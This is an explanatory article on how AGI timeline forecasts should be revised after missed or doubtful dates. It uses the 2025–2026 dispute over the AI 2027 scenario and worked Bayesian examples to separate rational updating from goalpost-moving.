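# Revising AGI timelines after missed dates: rational updating versus goalpost-moving

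## What an AGI forecast says and when it has missed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has settled the exact definition, so each forecaster supplies one. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Company leaders, academic researchers, forecasting websites and independent groups all publish timelines.

Predicted dates for AGI often go wrong. Some pass without AGI, and others look wrong years in advance because progress has been slower or faster than the forecaster expected. The forecaster then names a new date. Sceptics have the same problem when AI does something they had ruled out, and some respond by proposing a harder test. The evidence can justify either response, but either can also be goalpost-moving, which means changing what would count as success or failure after seeing the result, without conceding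 the original claim.

### The quarrel of November 2025

On April 3, 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future of AI. It follows a fictional company whose coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research. In the story, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, far beyond any human, by early 2028. The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers so that people could check the story later.

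Seven months after the AI 2027 scenario was published, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than it had described. He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He gave his own forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which he founded.

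Critics took this as a retreat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its national AI policy around an idea unsupported by sound analysis. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled. On November 22 the AI 2027 forecasters added a note to their website saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

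They had already given this explanation before November. When the scenario came out, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because it would have been "annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving that fast or faster.

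### Mode, median and tails

Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster spreads 100 percentage points of probability over the years in which AGI might arrive.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 8% | 11% |
| 2027 | 15% | 26% |
| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 9% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
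| 2036–2045 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2045, or never | 12% | 100% |

Her forecast is the whole table, which is a probability distribution, and any single date she gives a journalist is a summary of it. Her modal year is 2027, the only year with a probability of at least 15%. Her median is 2030, when the running total in the last column crosses 50%. The tails of the distribution are a 3% chance that AGI arrives within the year and a 12% chance that it takes more than two decades or never comes. An average date would be useless to her because "never" has no date to include.

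She can say without contradiction that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and that there is a 74% chance it will not exist when 2027 ends.

Her median is later than her mode because the table is lopsided. The present limits how early AGI can arrive, but it could come decades after the most likely year. A member of the AI Futures Project gave another reason in a discussion of the group's model. The computing power and research staff behind AI grow more slowly the further ahead one projects, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* pointed out that real crowd forecasts had the same shape in April 2025, when the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both showed a peak in or at the very end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

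Kokotajlo's median moved two years, from 2028 to about 2030. Much of the press reported a larger change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, from January 2026, said that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared an old mode with a new figure based on medians, and had taken that figure from a web page that by default showed the settings of another author, Eli Lifland, whose dates were later than Kokotajlo's. Marcus also overstated the change when he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not come this decade, since a median of around 2030 puts the odds close to even.

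### Four things that people call a miss

Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. The invented forecaster's median date has passed, but she gave this outcome a 45% chance, so it should not be very surprising to her or anyone else. A forecaster who sets her medians well will see about half of them pass without AGI. A long run of passed medians would count against her, though less so if all the dates came from one underlying belief about how fast AI improves.

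A scenario's headline year belongs to one path out of very many. Its writer has to choose details, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer suggested that however the world turns out, it will contain a lot of unlikely specifics, and Lifland broadly agreed. He said that he and his coauthors had tried to get the most important points right, and that for the timing, one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, they lose whatever probability they had placed on events moving that fast. Readers can't work out how large that probability was from a year in the title.

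Forecasters can also miss an intermediate marker, something they expected to happen on the way. *AI 2027* contains many of these, and some proved too conservative while others proved too aggressive. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). It also forecast that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026. In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that this had apparently not happened.

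Markers are useful because they provide evidence before a forecast's final date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converts the scenario's numerical markers into a pace of progress, where 1 means that events are on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. The estimate was roughly 0.65, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 0.75. At 0.65, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimate depends a good deal on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 0.58 to 0.66, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which were less favorable to the scenario.

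Other forecasts are flat assertions, which give a date but no probability. One forum post from 2025 is titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. In the same article in which he mocked the scenario, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, "and never was". AI companies also make such claims. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines that statement. As of December 2026, the forecast period had not yet ended.

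A single outcome can refute a flat assertion. If AGI arrives in 2028, Marcus was wrong, and he can't defend his claim by treating it as a mode or median. An outcome can also refute an intermediate marker that the forecaster stated flatly, but that only makes the final date more or less likely. If a forecast's median date passes without AGI, that alone doesn't refute the forecast, and the same is true of the year given in a scenario.

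Flat assertions can also be hard to check. Anthropic's "expect" might mean 55% or 95%. The forum post also claims that AGI will still not be "imminent" in 2030, which nobody can check without a definition of "imminent". If Trump leaves office in January 2029 and there is no AGI, the first half of Marcus's sentence will have proved true, but the second half will remain untested, since an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen.

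A single outcome can't cleanly refute a forecast stated as a probability, but it can show which of two forecasts did better. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an explosion in AI capabilities would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, according to the summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If 2029 begins without such AIs, Erdil's forecast will have done better because it gave that outcome about 80%, while Kokotajlo's gave it less than 50%, but Kokotajlo will not have said anything false.

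### What can change afterwards

Once a forecast looks wrong, the forecaster can change the date, the definition of AGI, or the conditions under which the forecast applies. A change of date is the easiest to see, because anyone can subtract the old date from the new one.

Definitions are harder to follow, because the same beliefs produce different dates for different milestones. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030 for a "superhuman coder" and 2031 for AGI. By AGI he meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. A forecaster who gave the first date one month and the second the next would seem to have pushed his forecast back a year, even though his beliefs hadn't changed. The group's chart of Kokotajlo's medians since 2018 has a mild form of this problem, because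 it connects his forecasts for "human-machine intelligence parity", a "point of no return", the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and AGI. The accompanying text gives the original wording for most of them, so readers can allow for the differences.

A forecast can define AGI and still leave room for argument. One on Astral Codex Ten defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A reader who wanted to bet on a related claim, about AI actually doing half of all knowledge work, first asked for a clear definition of "knowledge work" and wanted it to include jobs that did not exist yet.

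A change in a forecast's conditions is the easiest kind to overlook. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this before, since their supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns while some of them had made no such allowance. They made the change openly and before any deadline, which is the honest time to make it, but it still makes the forecasts harder to refute. If a government restricts AI and the forecast date then passes, somebody has to judge how much of the delay came from the restriction.

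### Evasion or learning

The charge of evasion against Kokotajlo and his co-authors is serious. They put a year in their title, and the scenario drew attention from Vice President Vance and the New York Times. If AGI had arrived in 2027, they would have taken credit for naming the year. When the year began to look doubtful, they pointed to a statistic that most of their readers had never heard of. Forecasters who can do this whenever a date approaches can never be shown to be wrong, and meanwhile officials and investors have acted on the headline date. Marcus thought that stories like *AI 2027* worked as marketing for the AI companies, whatever their authors intended.

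But a forecaster who sees slower progress than he expected and keeps his old date is ignoring evidence. Kokotajlo publicly replaced his date with a later one more than a year before the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the group's medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected. This is decent evidence that the group responds to news and does not simply postpone, although moving back towards 2027 also makes the title of its *AI 2027* scenario look more accurate.

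Alexander's post establishes that Kokotajlo is right about what he believed in April 2025, but Marcus has the better case on how the forecast was presented. AI 2027 introduced its story as a "best guess" of what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like, and the AI Futures Project later granted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

### Dates that come too late

A forecast can also miss by being too late, though both sides in November 2025 took it for granted that the danger lay in predicting AGI too soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd recounts. Todd also underestimated progress in 2025, when he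 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Misses like these attract less mockery, perhaps because they don't come to light on a date people were waiting for.

The AI 2027 team has also missed, in its case by underestimating progress. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published estimates of how fast Anthropic was making progress, and the team calculated from them that AI was speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.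 It gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The headline year is back, along with a complaint that mirrors one from a year earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are now shortening their timelines too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research. Tadepalli writes that whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon match top experts at everything else is a separate question, and that anyone who doubted that step before November has learned nothing about it from METR's report.

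## How far a missed date should move a forecast

A forecast can still be sound after its median date passes without AGI, but the forecaster has learned something, and her next date should usually be later. How much later depends on beliefs that can't be inferred from the old date. Two people who published the same median and saw the same uneventful years can both be right to choose new dates more than seven years apart.

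### Three forecasters with the same median

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and it doesn't arrive. To see how much this alone should change their forecasts, assume they learn nothing else in that time.

Anna had spread her probability evenly over ten years, with 10% on each, perhaps because she thought of AGI as an engineering project that was bound to finish within a decade. Five years have now passed without AGI, which rules out half of her original probability. Each of the remaining five years had 10% out of the surviving 50%, so each now has 20%. Her new median is halfway through those five years, at year 7.5 from the start.

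Ben thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, and that he knows this chance, called the hazard rate. His median is five years, so the chance of five years passing without AGI is one half. The chance of a single year passing without it is then the fifth root of one half, or about 0.87, which makes his hazard rate about 13% a year. The chance of another t years without AGI is 0.87 to the power t whenever he starts counting, so after five years without AGI his median is still five years away, at year 10.

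Clara also believes the hazard rate is constant, but she doesn't know whether it is, say, one chance in two each year or one in a hundred. She describes her uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, with shape 1 and rate 5 years. Her weight on any hazard rate λ is then proportional to e^(−5λ), so low rates get more weight than high ones. If the true rate is λ, the chance of no AGI by year t is e^(−λt). Averaged over her distribution, that chance is 5/(5 + t), which is one half when t is 5.

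After five years without AGI, Clara applies Bayes' rule by multiplying her weight on each rate λ by e^(−5λ), the chance of five such years at that rate. This reduces her weights on high rates the most. Her weights are now proportional to e^(−10λ), and the chance of a further t years without AGI is 10/(10 + t). That chance falls to one half after ten more years, so her new median is year 15.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI in the coming year, at the start | The same chance after five quiet years | New median | Remaining wait |
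|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (even spread over ten years) | 10% | 20% | Year 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| Ben (known constant hazard) | 13% | 13% | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Clara (unknown constant hazard) | 17% | 9% | Year 15 | 10 years |

None of the three has broken a rule of probability, but they disagree about whether a year without AGI makes AGI seem more likely the next year. Anna's pattern suits someone extrapolating a trend towards a threshold, and Clara's suits someone who has little idea how hard the problem is.

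Ben can say "five years away" every year until AGI arrives without contradicting himself. But at the start, he would have put the chance of still saying it after twenty years at only one in sixteen. Most people who got that far would doubt the 13% annual chance, but Ben can't, because he assumed he knew it. Real forecasters are probably somewhere between Ben and Clara. If Clara had been surer of the hazard rate, with a shape of 4 and the same initial median, five years without AGI would have moved her median only to about year 11.

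Clara's median remaining wait is always five years plus the time she has already waited. This resembles Lindy's law, which says that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) formalizes the law by making expected remaining life proportional to current age. Clara has no finite expected wait, because she gives some weight to hazard rates close to zero, but her median grows in much the same way.

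In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into it and that AGI had not arrived. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes beforehand that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

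Davidson rejected that figure because the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it was 1 in 300, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. Within his framework, anyone who put that chance below about 5% had to believe that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

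Davidson deliberately left out everything people know about what AI can do, so the 4% shouldn't guide a forecast made in December 2026. His calculation does show that the effect of a wait depends on how long the forecaster expected it to be. Sixty-four years without AGI should drastically change the forecast of someone who had expected it in five years, but barely change the forecast of someone who had expected it in three hundred.

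### What a miss does to rival models

Many forecasters weigh a few competing models of AI progress. One forecaster might think two models equally likely. If the fast model is right, AI will soon automate its own research, and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If the slow model is right, some important ability is still missing, and the chance is 10%. Her overall forecast is the average of the two, 45%.

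A forecaster puts 50% on a fast model of AI progress and 50% on a slow one, and 2030 ends without AGI. That outcome had a 20% chance under the fast model and a 90% chance under the slow one. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, is 90/20, or 4.5 in favor of the slow model. Her odds move from 1:1 to 4.5:1 in favor of the slow model, so her probability for the fast model drops to 18%. A second miss with the same probabilities would take it below 5%.

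Her median then moves later both because time has passed and because she now relies more on the model with the later dates, so it can easily move by more years than she has waited. Researchers who study how long machines and organisms last know this pattern well. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains that a mixture of two constant failure rates has a combined rate that falls over time towards the lower of the two.

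A miss is much weaker evidence against a less confident forecaster. Suppose one person gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date, a rival gave it 5%, and it doesn't arrive. They had given that outcome chances of 80% and 95%, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.2 in the rival's favor. Someone who had given the two forecasters equal weight should now give the first 46% and the rival 54%. If AGI had arrived, the Bayes factor would have been 4 in the first forecaster's favor, and that forecaster's weight would have risen to 80%.

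Scott Alexander applied the same arithmetic to the fear that sending Ukraine new weapons would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. His Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% risk with a theory that the risk is zero. If the two start out equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear strike move them only to 48.5% and 51.5%. The same reasoning applies to Alexander's view that things had about a one-in-five chance of moving as fast as the AI 2027 scenario. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, a reader who was undecided between his 20% and someone else's 5% has little reason to favor the 5%.

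The small losses from repeated misses multiply, which addresses the fair worry that this lets forecasters off too lightly. If one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the coming year, every year for ten years, and a rival gives it 5%, then ten years without AGI produce a Bayes factor of about 5.6 against the first forecaster. That is larger than the factor against the fast model from its single bad miss. A forecast that AGI is certain to arrive within a year is ruled out by one miss.

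### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Probability theory limits how a forecaster's beliefs may change. The best-known limit is conservation of expected evidence, named by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) states that if you average the probabilities you might hold after checking for the evidence, weighting each by how likely you are to end up there, you must get the probability you hold now. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

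The forecaster with two models followed this rule. Before 2030 ended, she saw a 55% chance of a miss, which would lower her trust in the fast model to 18%, and a 45% chance of AGI, which would raise it to 89%. Weighted by those chances, the two figures average 50%, which was her initial trust in the fast model.

Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took an evil life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she treats rapid progress as a sign that AGI is near and a slowdown as a sign that a breakthrough is overdue.

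A rational forecaster's numbers can drift steadily in one direction, as Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Many people also conclude that they never should, because a forecaster who can tell that her date will be later next year should move it now. Yudkowsky has encouraged this idea. Lewis quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky described being a slightly better Bayesian as a lifetime of watching other people update slowly in predictable directions.

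Conservation of expected evidence requires the possible changes in a person's confidence, weighted by their probabilities, to average zero, but a change in one direction can still be more likely than a change in the other. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines being 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, just before opening the newspaper that will settle it. He should be 99% sure that his confidence is about to rise, but he can't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

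The law also applies only to the probability of a fixed claim, not to a median date. Ben, with his 13% annual hazard rate, starts with a 50% probability that AGI will arrive by year 5. After one year without AGI, only four years remain, and the probability is about 43%. This doesn't break the law, because there was also a 13% chance that AGI would arrive during that year and raise the probability to 100%. If AGI still doesn't arrive, the probability falls to 34%, 24%, 13% and finally zero over the next four years.

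His median moves from year 5 to year 6 after one year without AGI, and he could have told you beforehand that there was an 87% chance of this. Averaged over all outcomes, including those in which AGI arrives that year and settles the date, his new median is about year 5.3, which is still later than the one he began with. The law does hold for his mean date, which is about year 7.2 at the start and on average stays the same a year later, but a forecaster who allows for "never" has no mean date.

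When Ben says each January that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, he is using the same words for a new claim, with a deadline one year later. Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of a single claim, so Ben can give each new claim 50% without violating it.

Lewis concludes that steady movement in one direction is a very unreliable sign of irrationality. To test whether a forecaster updates too slowly, he would check whether the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and whether her later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than her first ones. These checks require a record across many questions, which AGI's arrival can't provide by itself because it will happen at most once.

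He adds a warning for critics. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to each of ten events, everyone else gives 90%, and nine of them happen. The crowd will have moved towards the bold forecaster nine times out of ten, and he will feel vindicated, even though he scores worse than the crowd on any sound measure of accuracy. So when AI forecasters push back their dates, the sceptic they are moving towards didn't necessarily have the better forecast. That depends on how much probability he had put on what happened.

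### How large a reversal can be

Carlsmith's essay on the risk that AI destroys humanity includes a rule that also applies to dates. There should never be more than a 1-in-x chance that your probability for something will later be x times as high. If you give AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, there should be at most a one-in-four chance that you will ever give it 20%. If the chance were higher, the average of your future probabilities would already exceed 5%.

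This counts much more against sudden converts than against people whose dates slip. Suppose a sceptic gave AGI by 2030 a 2% chance in 2023 and gives it 30% now. In 2023 he should have put the chance of his estimate rising that far at no more than one in fifteen. He may have come across evidence that surprising, but if the evidence was roughly what he had expected, his 2% was wrong when he gave it.

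In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely. He isn't sure that he got enough bad news in between to justify it, and suspects that his first number was wrong. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and take the better number. A large revision can be correct even if it shows that the earlier forecast was bad. A forecaster who keeps her new number close to her old one to be consistent is making a second mistake.

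Some views even imply that a forecaster should expect her forecast to move away from what she thinks will happen. Carlsmith takes an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign after one mile. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is therefore 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, even though you expect to live. That rise is fine, but someone who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign must have started with different beliefs.

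### Reading a record of changes

Forecasters can also reverse their revisions. In the year and a half after AI 2027 appeared, the forecasters behind it moved their medians later and then earlier again, which raises the question of how much of this movement is rational. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. It is based on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

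"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures the movement of a forecast by squaring each change in its probability, p, and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Their smallest example uses two tosses of a fair coin and someone's belief that both will come up heads. The belief starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

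A forecaster who is asked once a year for the chance of AGI by a fixed date might answer 30%, 50%, 25% and 45%. The changes are 20, 25 and 20 percentage points, and their squares (0.04, 0.0625 and 0.04) add up to a movement of 0.1425. She has changed her mind a good deal, yet she is slightly less certain than when she began, because her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.2475.

This suggests that she is updating irrationally, but it doesn't prove it. The two quantities have to match only on average across all the paths her forecast could have taken, and we have seen only one. In the coin example too, half of the sequences have more movement than the average. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement on a single path would be strong evidence of irrational updating. If a rational forecaster starts at 30%, movement has at most a 5% chance of reaching 4.2, and a tighter formula of theirs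 lowers that threshold to about 2.5. She would need around sixty swings of twenty percentage points to reach the lower threshold.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested another way to judge such a path. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of moving to 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%, so she should expect ten round trips with a probability of less than half a percent. By the same method, the path from 30% to 50% to 25% to 45% has at most about a 22% chance, so a rational person could follow it without being especially unlucky.

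Very little movement doesn't prove that someone is updating badly either. If AGI doesn't come, Ben's probability for AGI by year 5 falls from 50% to zero with a total movement of only about 0.05, against an initial uncertainty of 0.25. He looks reluctant to face the evidence, but his small movement is balanced by the large movements on the other paths he might have followed, where AGI arrives and his probability jumps to 100%. A reply to *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives a more extreme example, in which someone spreads a 50% chance of catastrophe evenly over ten years. She changes her forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week, and makes a large change only if the catastrophe happens.

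The test becomes useful when there are many forecast paths to average. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. As a rule of thumb, the test needs a total movement of at least 3, which would take about twenty records like the invented one.

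Revisions are harder to judge when forecasters publish only dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational person, so a ten-year jump in an expected date means little unless we know how wide the forecaster's distribution was. Medians are no easier to judge. If a forecaster puts nearly half her probability before 2030, nearly half after 2045 and almost nothing in between, a trivial piece of news can move her median by fifteen years. To judge such a change, we need to know the spread of her forecast as well as its median.

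A forecast's spread can also widen for good reasons. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecasts less uncertain. The project replied that on average it should, or else the forecasters were doing something wrong. But it said uncertainty might well grow if AGI came to look further away, because that would stretch the late tail.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) gives some evidence about which mistakes to expect. In its experiment, 500 people saw clues of varying strength about which of two equally likely states was true. They moved too far when a clue should have taken them from 50% to below 60%, and not far enough when it should have taken them to two-thirds or more. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. Prices in sports betting and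 stock options also moved too much while the outcome was still far off.

If the same holds for AGI forecasts, people will overreact to some missed dates and underreact to others. When one forecast gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a date, a rival gave it 5%, and the date passes without AGI, confidence in the rival should rise only from 50% to 54%. People will probably overreact to that miss. The fast model's failure should raise confidence in the slow model from 50% to 82%, and people will probably underreact to it.

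### One piece of news, two directions

The discussion so far has covered only the passage of time as evidence. News about AI progress is harder to judge, because two people can rightly revise their forecasts in opposite directions after reading it.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. For years it had doubled about every seven months, and then it seemed to be doubling every four. In an online discussion, Eli Lifland said he thought how this changed a person's forecast should depend on where they started. He thought Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, was right to go a little lower, and that someone at 10% or less should probably have gone up. Lifland himself was at 20–25% and stayed about where he was.

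Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 2% if progress is slow, 25% if it is moderate and 80% if it is explosive. A new measurement then comes out, and everyone agrees that it had a 10% chance of appearing if progress is slow, 60% if it is moderate and 20% if it is explosive.

An optimist who began with 60% on explosive progress and 20% each on slow and moderate progress had a forecast of 53%. The measurement mildly disappoints her, and Bayes' rule lowers her forecast to 49%. A doubter who began with 80% on slow progress, 15% on moderate and 5% on explosive had a forecast of 9%. He learns that he was probably wrong about slow progress, and his forecast rises to 18%. They both interpret the measurement the same way, and the gap between their forecasts narrows from 44 points to 31.

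So a forecaster isn't necessarily biased if she lengthens her timeline on news that made others shorten theirs, but we can ask what measurement would have made her shorten it. By conservation of expected evidence, if a four-month doubling time lowers the optimist's forecast, some other result must raise it. If she can't name one, she is reasoning like the witch-trial courts Spee described, which treated both a good life and a bad one as evidence of guilt.

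### The years from 2028 to 2032

Ben's constant hazard rate leaves out how fast the resources going into AI are growing, which may matter a great deal. Davidson first counted calendar years as trials, then redid his calculation counting increases in the computing power used to develop AI instead. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow fast enough to fit many trials into a short time. The same reasoning implies that the yearly chance of AGI will fall when that growth slows.

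In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects a slowdown within a few years and calls 2028 to 2032 a possible make-or-break period. Until then, AI companies can grow very fast by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other industries. If current growth continues, AI will be using a huge share of all three by 2032, leaving little more to take. Training a single model at the next scale might also cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, and investors may refuse to pay for it unless AI is clearly about to replace human labor on a massive scale. After that, growth would depend on building new chip factories and improving the chips. Wiblin thinks AGI would almost certainly still come, but more slowly.

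The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose Ben's annual hazard rate is 13% for the first five years, then drops to 4% because the easy growth is over. His first median is year 5. After one year without AGI, the four remaining years at 13% carry only a 43% chance of AGI, so his median moves into the 4% period, to year 8.4. Each of the next four years without AGI adds another 3.4 years. By the end of year 5, his median is year 22, which is 17 years away, compared with five years away at the start.

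Ben has kept every belief he started with, and the whole series of dates follows from the forecast he made on the first day, though to an observer he would seem to be abandoning his position. He could have published the series in advance, and it would have been wise to do so, because afterwards nobody can easily tell whether he planned the revisions or improvised them.

How much real forecasters should lengthen their timelines after 2032 depends on how closely AI progress follows resources. AI companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until the returns shrank and then found another, but Wiblin doesn't know whether they will do so again.

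An earlier version of the argument failed. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled that, between about 2018 and 2021, a few people reasoned from an OpenAI blog post that put the doubling time of training compute at 3.4 months. At that rate, training a single model would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, which was unsustainable, so they concluded that either AGI would arrive before 2025 or AI would enter a long slump. Neither happened. Compute had been doubling every six to ten months, and each increase produced more progress than people had expected, so the estimate of when growth would have to slow was wrong. The 2032 estimate could be wrong too, and a forecaster who says so in 2033 might be right. But she would be defending her forecast by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, a supporting assumption about how fast resources can grow, and she would need evidence for the change beyond the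 fact that AGI had not arrived.

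## How to tell a revision from an evasion

A forecaster whose date has passed can nearly always blame something other than her main idea, such as an unexpected shortage of chips, a loss of investor confidence, or government intervention. Sometimes she is right. Physicists make similar excuses, and some of their best discoveries began that way, so philosophers of science have argued for a century about when such excuses are legitimate.

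### Popper's rule

In Vienna in 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper noticed that Einstein's theory of gravity could be proved wrong, while the followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler took no such risk. Einstein's theory predicted how much starlight would bend as it passed close to the sun, and photographs of an eclipse that year could have contradicted it. When Popper told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and credited his "thousandfold experience". Popper concluded that a theory is weak if it fits everything that could happen, because a good theory rules some things out.

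*Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962) describes two ways to protect a theory from refutation. Astrologers do it in advance, by making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. Marx's followers did it after some of the theory's early, definite predictions turned out false, by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Popper thought this kind of rescue was always possible, but that it destroyed or at least lowered the theory's scientific standing.

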